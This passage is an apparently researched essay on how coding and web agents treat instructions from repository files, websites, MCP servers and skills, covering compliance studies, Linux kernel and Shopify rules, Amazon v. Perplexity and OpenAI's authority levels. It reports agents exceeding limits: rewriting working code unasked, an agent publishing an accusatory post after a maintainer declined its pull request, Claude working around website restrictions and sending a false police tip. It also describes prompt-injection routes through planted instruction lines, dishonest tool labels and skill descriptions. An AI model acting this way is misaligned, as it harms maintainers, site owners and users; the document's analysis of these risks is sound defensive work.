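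Projects differ on whether agents should disclose their involvement. Among repositories with rules on commit messages, 7.5 percent prohibit crediting an AI tool, about twice as many as require it. Rules for pull requests, which are proposals to change a project, more often require disclosure of AI use (5.8 percent) than prohibit it (1.9 percent). An agent therefore can't assume that one project's convention applies to another.

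About 74 percent of the instructions give no reason. A newcomer could ask a colleague why a strange command is necessary, but an agent often has only the command, which makes it harder for the agent to tell an unusual but sensible requirement from a mistake or a planted instruction.

The author of an instruction may also be hard to identify. About 16 percent of the instruction sets show signs of being generated by a tool, usually the Claude Code command that drafts a CLAUDE.md from the existing code. In 44 repositories, the web framework Next.js had inserted a block of text warning that the framework may differ from what the model learned in training. Almost 18 percent of the sets were first added in a commit with an AI tool's signature. The true share of sets written with AI is probably higher, because many tools leave no signature and some projects forbid one.

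Most llms.txt files come from templates, so finding a sentence in one does not prove that a maintainer chose it. The same is true of instruction files, though there is somewhat more reason to rely on them because 82 percent of the sets changed after they were created. But agents made some of those changes too, so an agent may be following advice that another agent wrote and nobody checked.

### What a user accepts by trusting a folder

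A repository can include settings for the coding tool as well as notes for the model. Partly because of these settings, tools such as Codex and Claude Code ask users whether they trust a folder when they first open it. *Codex CLI Configuration Hierarchy* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that Codex loads a repository's .codex settings only if the user has trusted the project. Those settings can choose the model, connect the agent to outside tools through MCP, and control which environment variables its commands receive. These variables are values that programs read from the system, and they sometimes include passwords.

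Claude Code applies a similar trust rule to hooks in a repository's settings. A user who agrees to trust a repository may therefore let the people who wrote it run commands on the user's computer. This is a bigger concession than letting the model read their advice, because the model can recognize a harmful suggestion in AGENTS.md and decline it, but a hook runs regardless of what the model decides.

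A CLAUDE.md file can import another file by including its path after an "@" sign. If the path leads outside the working directory, Claude Code lists the file and requests separate approval before loading it. Anthropic says this protects users from files that other people have added to a shared project. Without the check, a stranger's CLAUDE.md could load a private document from the user's home directory into the context window. Claude Code requests this approval only once per project, and the imports stay off if the user declines.

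Trusting a folder is an explicit way to delegate authority, but a crude one. The user may agree before reading any of the files, and a later update to the project can change them.

Someone who only wants to find out what a project does can set "Project instructions" in Claude Code to load only their organization's managed file. The agent can still open the project's AGENTS.md as an ordinary document and report its contents. A repository cannot reverse this choice, because Claude Code ignores that setting in a project's own settings files.

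## Whether repository instructions are followed and whether they help

Someone who adds an AGENTS.md file to a project hopes that agents will follow it and do better work as a result. Following the file doesn't guarantee better work, since its advice may be useless or wrong. In experiments with honest files, the leading agents have followed most instructions but solved about as many tasks without the files as with them.

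### How often agents comply

An agent that runs a project's tests may have planned to do so anyway, so the test run is weak evidence that it followed the repository's instruction file. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, avoided this problem with a rule that no agent would follow by chance. The file told Claude Code to start every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". The agent never added the comment without the file, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it to about 60 to 68 percent of functions when the file was present.

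McMillan ran 1,650 sessions, varying the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule and the number of files. None of these changes detectably affected compliance, and neither did adding a second file that prohibited such comments. Compliance depended much more on the task, ranging from 84 percent for building a button to 45 percent for reworking a sidebar. These results don't support the usual advice to keep instruction files short, but they concern one trivial rule. A long file with many demanding rules could still cause problems.

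The wording of a rule can greatly affect how often agents follow it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added a similar rule to the files of 86 Python tasks and counted a session as compliant only if the agent marked every function. Claude Opus 5 complied in 78 percent of sessions when the rule was a direct order and 64 percent when it began with "If you add or modify a Python function". Claude Sonnet 5 complied in 72 percent of sessions when the rule was a direct order and 17 percent when it was a prohibition. Two open-weight models, running in a different coding tool, stayed below 21 percent for every wording. A project that writes one file for all agents therefore can't assume that they will follow it equally reliably.

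Models complied somewhat more often when the rules were more realistic. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 256 rules about things like code style and workflow, and the models followed 72 to 86 percent of them. They followed 66 to 79 percent of the rules that went against their usual habits. These figures are rough because an AI judge helped decide most verdicts, and an earlier version of the judging process agreed with human reviewers only 69 percent of the time.

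Huang and colleagues also ran a smaller test of conflicting instructions on nine older models. The models gave project files the same priority as system prompts and user instructions, and higher priority than tool descriptions. Under the AGENTS.md rules, the user's request should override the file, so these models did not reliably apply the intended order.

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, examined commits that agents had made in real repositories. They prompted a language model to turn each instruction into a small checking program, and could test 2,053 instructions this way. On average, agents followed an instruction in 60 percent of the commits it applied to. They always followed 54 percent of the instructions and never followed 37 percent.

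Some of that split comes from limited data, since half the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, but most of it remained when the researchers looked only at instructions that applied to at least five. The checking programs are a bigger concern, because 29 percent of a sample of 94 did not test the instruction correctly. Some were too strict, for instance treating an example in the file as a requirement, while others tended to count irrelevant commits as compliant. The method also misses instructions such as "run the linter", which leave no trace in the finished code.

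Agents seem to comply least when a project asks them not to contribute at all. Tsuchida and colleagues cite an evaluation in which four models never obeyed rules requiring them to decline a contribution, even when the prompt included the rule's exact text. Such a rule conflicts with the user's request, whereas advice on code style only affects how the agent carries it out. Projects that want to keep agents away should therefore not rely on an instruction file.

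### Whether agents solve more tasks

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive test of whether the files help. Existing benchmarks used popular projects that had no instruction files, so the researchers built CTXbench from 12 less popular Python projects that had them. They filtered 5,694 pull requests down to 138 tasks, which included bug fixes and new features. For each task, an AI agent wrote a detailed description and a set of tests that any correct solution should pass. The researchers inspected both and corrected tests that were too closely tied to the original solution.

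They also used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, an older benchmark based on real problems in popular Python projects. Four combinations of coding tool and model attempted the tasks: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. Each attempted them once without an instruction file and once with a file it had generated using its tool's recommended command. On CTXbench, each also attempted the tasks once with the file the project's developers had written.

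Generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5 percent on SWE-bench Lite and 2 percent on CTXbench. Developers' files raised it by 2.4 percent, and helped every combination except Claude Code. None of these changes was statistically significant. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), but this was one of four comparisons and the p-value was only just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

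The effect on cost was clearer. Generated files raised the average cost of a task by 20 percent on SWE-bench Lite and 23 percent on CTXbench. With the developers' files, the average cost of a CTXbench task rose from $1.15 to $1.30 for Claude Code and from $0.38 to $0.54 for Codex with GPT-5.2.

Much of the extra cost seems to come from agents doing what the files asked. They ran more tests, searched more of the repository and read more files. They used uv, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that a failure to follow instructions cannot explain the lack of improvement.

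The repository overviews in instruction files did not help agents find the code they needed to change. Most developer-written files and nearly all the files generated by three of the four models had an overview, but agents took about as many steps to reach that code as they did without the files. GPT-5.1 mini took more steps, partly because it kept looking for and rereading instruction files already in its context window. The researchers recommend leaving out generated files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that the README doesn't already cover.

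*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reached a similar result with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. The 17 tasks came from three Python projects: a package manager, a library for a cloud service and a compiler. Codex attempted all 17 and Claude Code attempted 15, running each task three times under each of three conditions, for 288 valid runs. An attempt succeeded if it passed the original pull request's tests, which the agent could not see.

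| Guidance | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages to read when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Two of the three wikis were at least ten times as long as the AGENTS.md file, so the wiki condition differed in more than the form of the advice.

Khatri added an equivalence test, which checks whether the plausible range for a difference lies within a chosen margin, because failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. The differences between conditions stayed within 10 percentage points for Claude Code and 15 for Codex. Khatri does not treat this as strong evidence of equivalence. In simulations, a study of this size detected a true difference of 30 points only 57 percent of the time, and reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. The study would therefore probably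 miss a small benefit like the one Gloaguen and colleagues observed.

In the near misses Khatri examined, the agents had usually chosen the wrong design or made a mistake in the code, and did not appear to lack any fact about the project that an instruction file could have supplied. In one case, the agent had learned the relevant rule from the code but implemented it incorrectly. Khatri ran two of these tasks another 36 times, and neither agent did better with guidance than without it.

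### Savings in time and tokens

A file that doesn't help an agent solve more tasks might still help it work faster. Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, had Codex recreate 124 small pull requests from 10 repositories, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. The file reduced the median time from 99 to 70 seconds (28.6 percent) and median output tokens by 16.6 percent. Median total tokens, which include the text the model reads, barely changed. The researchers did not test whether the code was correct, but they checked 50 of the tasks to make sure Codex had made a real attempt.

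Griffiths, writing for the foundation that maintains AGENTS.md, compared two copies of one software project, one of which had a twelve-line instruction file. In the first attempt at the harder of two tasks, GitHub Copilot's command-line agent was 44 percent slower with the file. Griffiths then ran each task five times with the file and five times without it. The median time was 27 percent lower with the file on one task and 9 to 10 percent lower on the other.

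Much of the saving on the harder task came from avoiding occasional unnecessary work. In two of the five runs without the file, the agent wasted time finding its way around the project again or ran a production build that nobody had requested. It did neither in any run with the file.

Khatri found a similar effect in the compiler project, whose file warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.7 times per attempt without the file and 2.4 times with the file in its prompt. Attempts with the file also took about 23 percent less time. The effect did not appear in Codex's running times or in the cloud library, and Khatri found it only after looking for patterns in the data. Still, it shows how a single fact can be worth including if an agent would otherwise learn it slowly.

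### Why the results differ

Lulla and colleagues and Gloaguen and colleagues both tested Codex, using closely related models, although Khatri suggests that their results may differ because one group tested Codex and the other Claude. The two groups measured different things, and a file could save time without increasing the number of tasks solved. But their findings on token use do conflict. Lulla and colleagues found that Codex produced fewer output tokens with a file, while Gloaguen and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 spent about 20 percent more tokens on reasoning when it had a developer-written file.

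The choice of tasks may explain part of this. Lulla and colleagues used only pull requests with at most 100 changed lines, whereas the original changes in CTXbench averaged 119 lines. They also used only projects whose instruction files described both the code's structure and its conventions. Following an instruction to run every test also costs more in some projects than in others, so there may be no general answer to whether instruction files save money.

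Models affect the results too, because a file can only change the outcome of a task that the agent sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted in Khatri's study, six had mixed results for one agent but not the other. The same set of tasks might therefore be able to reveal a benefit for Codex but not for Claude Code. Random variation can also mislead, as it did in Griffiths's first run. Gloaguen and colleagues used many more tasks but tested each only once per condition.

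The studies also differ in how much the file could add. Gloaguen and colleagues gave agents detailed task descriptions written by a language model, as did Lulla and colleagues. A real user's request may be much vaguer, which would leave more for the instruction file to clarify. Griffiths saw the larger saving on the more ambiguous of the two tasks, although two tasks are too few to establish a pattern.

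Tests also miss much of what projects put in these files. An agent that ignored Tidepool's rule against editing stations.py by hand could still pass every test. CTXbench's tests are meant to accept any solution that fixes the described problem, including one that the project's maintainers would reject for breaking their conventions. The results therefore don't show that the files fail to do what many developers write them to do. Even where a file improves how an agent works, the final result may not improve. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), a review of 164 scholarly works, found this to be common when developers improve one part of a coding agent's system.

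### When an obeyed file is wrong

Following a well-intentioned instruction file can also do harm. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file contradicted the existing code. The instruction might be to report messages with "print", for example, when every module used a logging library. Claude Code and Codex then added a feature to each project, and 90 percent of their choices followed the file.

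Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex also changed existing code to match the file, and 17 of those rewrites made the project's original tests fail.

Following the file was sometimes reasonable. An agent may have no way to tell whether the instructions are out of date or the team is partway through adopting a new convention. Rewriting working code was harder to defend, because the user had asked only for a new feature.

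Xu and Wu attribute the behavior to the file arriving in a user message, while the code arrives as tool output, which developers train models to give less weight. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers never delivered the file as tool output for comparison.

As a remedy, they added a sentence to the user's personal instruction file telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4 to 91 percent. Codex stopped rewriting existing code, and every run passed its tests. A user can therefore limit a project file's authority in advance without knowing which of its lines are wrong.

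Instruction files are useful to honest projects because agents tend to follow them, but that tendency would also help anyone who managed to plant a harmful line in one. An attacker may need only one agent to obey once, so a compliance rate of 60 or 80 percent could be enough for an attack even though it is too low for a project that needs its rule followed every time.

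## Rules that websites, projects and tools set for visiting agents

The advice in an honest AGENTS.md file usually helps the user as well as the project, but other rules mainly serve the people who write them. Maintainers with too much code to review may want fewer contributions, a shop may want customers to visit in person, and a toolmaker may want agents to choose its product over a rival's. Such rules can be legitimate, but an agent can't assume that its user would want it to follow them.

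### Who may sign a Linux patch

The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, agreed at their 2025 Maintainers Summit to publish rules for AI coding assistants. Levin's *docs*, the patch that added the rules, also put a notice in the project's README. The notice begins "CRITICAL: If you are an LLM or AI-powered coding assistant" and requires the reader to follow the rules before contributing.

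The notice's capital letters and direct address to the model could just as easily appear in a prompt injection. It is more trustworthy than its tone suggests because it covers only contributions to the Linux kernel, and the maintainers decide which of those to accept. Someone who asks an agent to modify a private copy of Linux isn't contributing, so the rules don't apply.

The main rule in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* is that AI agents must not add the "Signed-off-by" line at the end of a patch. A contributor uses this line to certify, under the Developer Certificate of Origin, that they have the right to submit the code under the project's license, and according to the documentation only humans can legally do that. The person submitting the patch must review the code, check its licensing, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility.

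This is only a small burden on the user, and it protects them. An agent that signed for its user would be making a legal statement in their name about code they might never have read.

The rules for finding bugs require more work. The agent must first read all the relevant process documentation, without relying on passages found by keyword search. For any bug that isn't trivial, it must try to write a reproducer, a test that triggers the bug, and stop if the bug turns out not to be real. It must then write a fix, check that it works, and state anything it could not build or test. According to the documentation, these rules exist because maintainers "waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes".

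Finally, the agent must leave the result for its user to review and "must never send anything itself". Suppose a user asks an agent to find a bug in the kernel and email a fix to the maintainers. The agent can't send the email, but it can still prepare the patch, draft the email and explain why the user has to send it. This gives the user most of what they asked for and ensures that a person has the chance to read the report before the maintainers receive it.

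### How the kernel's disclosure rule failed

The original rules also required an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version, to help the project track AI's role in its development. Some developers objected that the line advertised proprietary products. In July 2026, Brauner shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM" (*coding-assistants*, 2026).

That month, another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed dropping the requirement. He argued that not everyone followed it and that it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information. Pinchart (2026), in *Documentation*, replied that a separate kernel document still asked contributors to disclose their use of such tools, and that the rules for AI assistants should mention this.

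By October, Levin, who had written the original rules, was also proposing to remove the line. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of the 18,533 commits in a recent version included the line, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Some contributors didn't know about the requirement and others ignored it on purpose, so maintainers couldn't conclude anything from a missing line.

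The maintainers had no way to enforce the rule either. One developer pointed out in *coding-assistants*, a discussion on the kernel's mailing list, that contributors can deny having used AI, and that extra scrutiny for those who disclose it gives others a reason to hide it. Another replied that kernel development depends on trust, and that maintainers will be stricter with someone who has deceived them. Maintainers can only respond this way if they discover the deception.

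Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported that key maintainers had agreed to drop the AI tag requirement, and by November it was gone from the kernel's rules for AI assistants. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, still asks contributors to explain which tools they used, what prompts they gave and which parts of the patch the tools produced. It exempts trivial help, such as spelling corrections. Individual maintainers may treat generated code like any other code, ask for more testing or reject it outright.

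LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) argues that removing the line will make it harder to trace defects to AI and to enforce the kernel's copyright, since American law does not protect purely AI-generated material. These concerns are reasonable, but the line appeared on a tenth of commits, so it was already a poor record for either purpose.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, requires contributors to disclose AI help but prohibits "assisted-by" lines and listing an AI tool as a co-author, according to a message in *coding-assistants*. An agent that added an "assisted-by" line to every patch would have followed the kernel's rules in early 2026 but would break the current Kubernetes ones. Agents have to check each project's policy and recheck it later, since policies can change, as the kernel's did twice in a few months.

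### The contribution that matplotlib declined

A project can also refuse an agent's contribution. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the pull request offered a minor speed improvement in response to an issue labeled "Good first issue". The account appeared to belong to an agent running on OpenClaw, software for operating AI agents with little supervision. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request.

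Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* attributes the decision to a policy requiring human contribution. Shambaugh also explained on the pull request that the project reserved some easy issues for people new to open source. An agent that solved one of these issues would defeat part of the issue's purpose, even if the code was good. Besides speed, the project's goals included trust and limiting the burden on reviewers.

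The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. This was a much more serious failure than opening the pull request. An agent might honestly mistake a label inviting newcomers for an invitation to anyone, but a maintainer's decision to decline a contribution is clear. A user can authorize an agent to offer code to a project, but cannot give it a right to have the code accepted. If the user still wants the improvement, the license allows them to keep it in their own copy.

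A written policy works only if the agent finds and obeys it, and the models in an evaluation described earlier never obeyed rules that required them to decline a contribution. Closing a pull request works regardless of what the agent does next, but it takes maintainers' time, which a policy against AI contributions is partly meant to save.

### Shopify's rule for checkouts

Online shops have a more direct financial interest in how agents behave. In July 2025, Modern Retail's *Shopify quietly sets boundaries for AI agents on merchant sites* (2025) reported a new message in the robots.txt files of shops that use Shopify's online store software. The message prohibits automated scraping, "buy-for-me" agents and "any end-to-end flow that completes payment without a final review step". Shopifreaks' *Shopify & Amazon block agentic AI bots and begin the war* (2025) quotes a longer version that begins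 "Checkouts are for humans" and directs developers to Checkout Kit, Shopify's tool for building checkout into other software.

The message may prohibit all agents that buy on someone's behalf, or only those that pay before a person has reviewed the order. An agent can comply with both readings by filling the basket and letting the user review the order and pay. This also protects the user from an expensive mistake, so the user's interests and the shop's mostly coincide. The instruction to use Checkout Kit is more clearly in Shopify's own interest.

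A shopping agent may never see this message. Crawler software is built to read Allow and Disallow rules and skips prose, while an agent in a user's browser has little reason to open robots.txt. PYMNTS's *Shopify Lays Out New Rules Governing AI Agents* quotes Ilya Grigorik, a technical adviser at Shopify, saying the message "doesn't add or remove any rules for bots or agents". Shopify also supplied the text for many companies' shops, including Allbirds and Brooklinen, so its presence doesn't show that a particular merchant objects to agents.

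Shopify has since given shops a file that agents are more likely to read. In the forum thread *Llms.txt and agents.md*, a Shopify employee explains that a shop's llms.txt address now redirects to /agents.md, the main file through which agents learn about the shop. Merchants can edit this file, which has a different purpose from the similarly named AGENTS.md files in code repositories.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

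Amazon tried to enforce its refusal in court. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account, look at products and start purchases when the user asks. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products did not have permission to use the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in its web requests, which would have let Amazon recognize and block it.

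Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Both claims depend on whether someone accessed a computer without authorization. On 9 March 2026, a district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during the case. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because Perplexity lacked Amazon's authorization, whether or not users had given theirs. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reports that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and required it to destroy data it had obtained there.

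The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the injunction later that month, according to Weld (2026) in *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping*. On 4 August, the court vacated the injunction and sent the case back to the district court, in an opinion by Smith (2026), *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*.

McCarthy (2026) explains in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the appeals court judges thought the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers within the meaning of the CFAA, with the help of Perplexity's tool, and that Perplexity itself had not. If Perplexity did not access the computers, it did not need Amazon's authorization under that law.

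Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling and called Perplexity's assistant "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, so the assistant can continue to shop on Amazon for its users. These rulings concern only the temporary order and don't finally decide whether Perplexity broke the law.

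### Whether the user's permission is enough

The case for relying on the user's permission is that the account and the money belong to the user. Amazon lets its customers browse and buy, which they have always done through another company's software. If a customer may click a button, it is hard to see why they may not ask a program to click it for them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* summarizes the ruling in similar terms. The institute had filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the law.

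Giving site owners a veto could also harm competition. A large shop could admit its own assistant and exclude all others, or block any agent that compares prices. According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026), the Ninth Circuit wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, were among the organizations that supported Perplexity in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

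The opposing argument is that users can't grant permission they don't have, because the site belongs to Amazon and a customer's account comes with conditions. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) cites *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a Ninth Circuit case in which users had willingly shared their Facebook logins with a company. The court held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, and that continuing after a written demand to stop violated the CFAA. On appeal, Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation," according to Konnath's *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot* (2026).

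Site owners also have practical reasons to want to know when a visitor is an agent. An agent can make mistakes or fall for a scam while logged in to a customer's account, and the shop may have to deal with the resulting complaints and refunds. The shop can't take precautions if it doesn't know that an agent is there. But it can easily block an agent that identifies itself, and the user's permission would then have no practical effect.

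The two Ninth Circuit decisions are compatible if it matters where the software runs. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* stresses that Comet's requests went from the user's browser to Amazon without passing through Perplexity's servers. Many other agents use a browser on their developer's servers. Their position is probably closer to Power Ventures', even though the user may have made the same request and may not know which kind of agent they are using.

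The August ruling also does not affect contracts. The Fashion Law notes that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A user who sends an agent to a site whose terms prohibit agents might breach those terms or lose their account, even if nobody has broken a hacking law. Because the user would bear these consequences, an agent that knows about such a term has a reason to mention it before logging in, whichever side of the argument its developer favors.

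### Instructions that come with a tool

A toolmaker's text can reach the model before the agent has visited anything. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent's application, the client, to servers that offer tools. When the client connects, the server introduces itself and may include a field called "instructions". For an invented service based on the Tidepool library, part of that reply might look like this:

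```
{
  "serverInfo": { "name": "tidepool", "version": "3.1.0" },
  "instructions": "Call find_station before get_tides.
                   All times are in UTC."
}
```

The client then requests a list of the server's tools. Each tool has a name, a list of the inputs it accepts and usually a description in ordinary language. The client normally passes this information to the model, which uses it to decide which tool to call. This lets a model that has never seen Tidepool look up the station first and convert the times correctly.

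The November 2025 version of the MCP specification compares a server's instructions field to a hint for the model and allows the client to add it to the system prompt. Models generally give the system prompt high priority, so text from an unknown server could influence the model more there than it would on a web page. To limit this risk, a client could instead label the text with the server's name and keep it separate from the application's own rules.

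Even an honest toolmaker may write instructions that favor its own product. Suppose a user has connected two travel services, and one company tells the model to use its search "before any other travel tool". The company can explain how its search works, but it has no authority to decide which service the user should try first. An agent comparing fares should ignore that instruction and still follow the company's advice about date formats.

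Under the specification, clients should treat descriptions of a tool's behavior as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This includes annotations, which are labels for properties such as whether a tool only reads data or might delete something. If a client skipped its usual confirmation for every tool labeled "read-only," a dishonest server could avoid that confirmation by putting the label on a tool that deletes files.

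The specification also calls for the user's consent before a tool runs, but acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. It leaves each client's developer to decide which servers count as trusted. In practice, a server often counts as trusted because the user or their employer chose to add it. That choice delegates some authority, as trusting a folder does, but the server can later change its tools and their descriptions. A client could limit this problem by showing the user what has changed before passing the new text to the model.

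An agent may also come across a server that no principal has chosen. For example, many of the llms.txt files that Wix generates include the address of an MCP service. The agent can learn from the file that the service exists, but connecting would bring in more text from the same outsider, along with tools for taking actions. The agent needs a reason to connect beyond the listed address, such as a user's request to book an appointment through that site.

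### Skills that a user installs

A skill is a folder of instructions that teaches an agent how to do a particular kind of job, such as filling in a PDF form. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and later published it as an open standard. Each skill has a file called SKILL.md, which begins with a name and a description:

```
---
name: tide-charts
description: Draws tide charts. Use when the user asks
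  for a chart of tide times.
---
```

An agent initially loads only the name and description of each installed skill, so a user can install dozens of skills without filling the context window. If a user's request seems to match a description, the agent reads the rest of that skill's SKILL.md and follows its directions. These may refer to other documents in the folder or to scripts that the agent can run.

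Installing a skill is fairly strong evidence that the user wants the agent to follow it, stronger than if the agent had just come across a file on the web. But the skill's author also writes the description that determines when the agent will use it. A description such as "Use for every request" would extend the author's influence far beyond tide charts. The agent should therefore judge the skill's scope by the job the user installed it for.

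The format also has an experimental field that lists tools the skill may use without further approval, so a user who thinks they are installing advice may also be granting permissions. Anthropic recommends using skills only from trusted sources and inspecting others carefully, since some people have published malicious ones.

### Permission manifests

Much of the difficulty with Shopify's message comes from putting a rule about purchases into a file designed for crawling. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* proposes a file made for the purpose, called agent-permissions.json, in which a website states what visiting agents may do on its pages. A simplified manifest for an invented shop might look like this:

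```
{
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "read_content", "selector": "*",
      "allowed": true },
    { "verb": "click_element", "selector": "#pay-now",
      "allowed": false }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST",
      "description": "Show the user the full price,
                      including delivery" }
  ]
}
```

The verb identifies a kind of action, and the selector identifies the parts of a page the rule covers. Selectors use the notation web designers use to style parts of a page. In this manifest, agents may read everything but may not click the element named "pay-now".

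Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle from this shop. The agent's software fetches the manifest when it first opens the site. The model reads the product page, puts the kettle in the basket and proposes to click the payment button. Before clicking, the software checks the action against the rules, finds the one for "pay-now" and blocks the click. The model tells the user that the basket is ready, gives the full price and asks them to complete the payment.

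Ordinary code can check the first two rules, so the model doesn't have to interpret them or agree with them. But the model has to understand the guideline about the price and apply it with judgment. Because that guideline is text from a third party, it carries the risks of in-band instructions. For example, a shop could use this part of the manifest to ask agents to recommend its extended warranty. The format also lets a site point agents to an application programming interface (API), a channel designed for software, which could work better for both the site and the agent than imitating a person's clicks.

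A manifest is voluntary, like robots.txt. A rule will also stop matching if the shop redesigns its checkout and renames the button. Some agents work from screenshots and click at a position on the screen, so their software would have to work out which element is there before it could apply a rule. In the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, a manifest would let Amazon state its refusal precisely, but people who think the user's permission is enough would still see no duty to obey.

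### When agents work around a restriction

An agent can also understand a restriction and try to get past it. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a review of cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most of the cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

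These cases do not show how often Claude ignores restrictions. Anthropic was looking for unintended actions, so its review would leave out the times when Claude met a restriction and stopped. Some of the actions came from evaluations, where a model may push harder to complete its task than it would for an ordinary customer. Still, the review is evidence against assuming that an agent will stop when it encounters a rule. An agent trained to finish difficult tasks may treat a refusal as one more obstacle, like a broken link.

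The cases also included harm to people who had no part in the test. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, a report in Fortune, describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a made-up tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam. A tip form has to be open to strangers, and its owner can't easily exclude agents without also discouraging witnesses, so the owner has to rely on visitors to use it honestly.

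Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outside websites during the tests whether or not the model respects their rules. Agents that work for customers often need the live web, so their developers also have to train them to recognize when a third party's refusal means they should stop.

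## How AI developers tell their models to treat outside instructions

A model's developer ranks above the business that deploys an agent and the user, so it can decide in advance how much weight the model should give to text from third parties. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude both treat an instruction in a web page or file as information, which the agent should act on only if doing so serves what its principals want. The two companies differ on how much the model should rely on its own judgment and on what it owes the people who wrote the text.

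OpenAI revises its Model Spec often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an update in August 2026, and the company announced a larger reorganization on 29 October in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an older one and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". The October 2025 version sets out that order in detail.

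### OpenAI's levels of authority

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec assigns every instruction a level, and higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. In the spec, "developer" means a customer who builds an application on the model.

| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Model Spec rules that no message can override |
| System | OpenAI, through other Model Spec rules or system messages |
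| Developer | The application's developer, plus some defaults in the Model Spec |
| User | The person using the application, plus some defaults |
| Guideline | Weaker defaults that context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, file attachments, images, audio and the model's own earlier messages |

The model first collects the instructions in the Model Spec and in the unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. It drops any that conflict with higher-level instructions, that a later message at the same level replaces, or that look like a mistake, then follows the rest. It doesn't collect instructions from text with no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives that text authority.

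A website owner therefore gains nothing by writing more forcefully. OpenAI also tells the model not to let lower-level text change how it interprets a higher-level rule, whether that text is an order to ignore previous instructions, a warning that thousands of people will die, or a clever argument about what the rule means.

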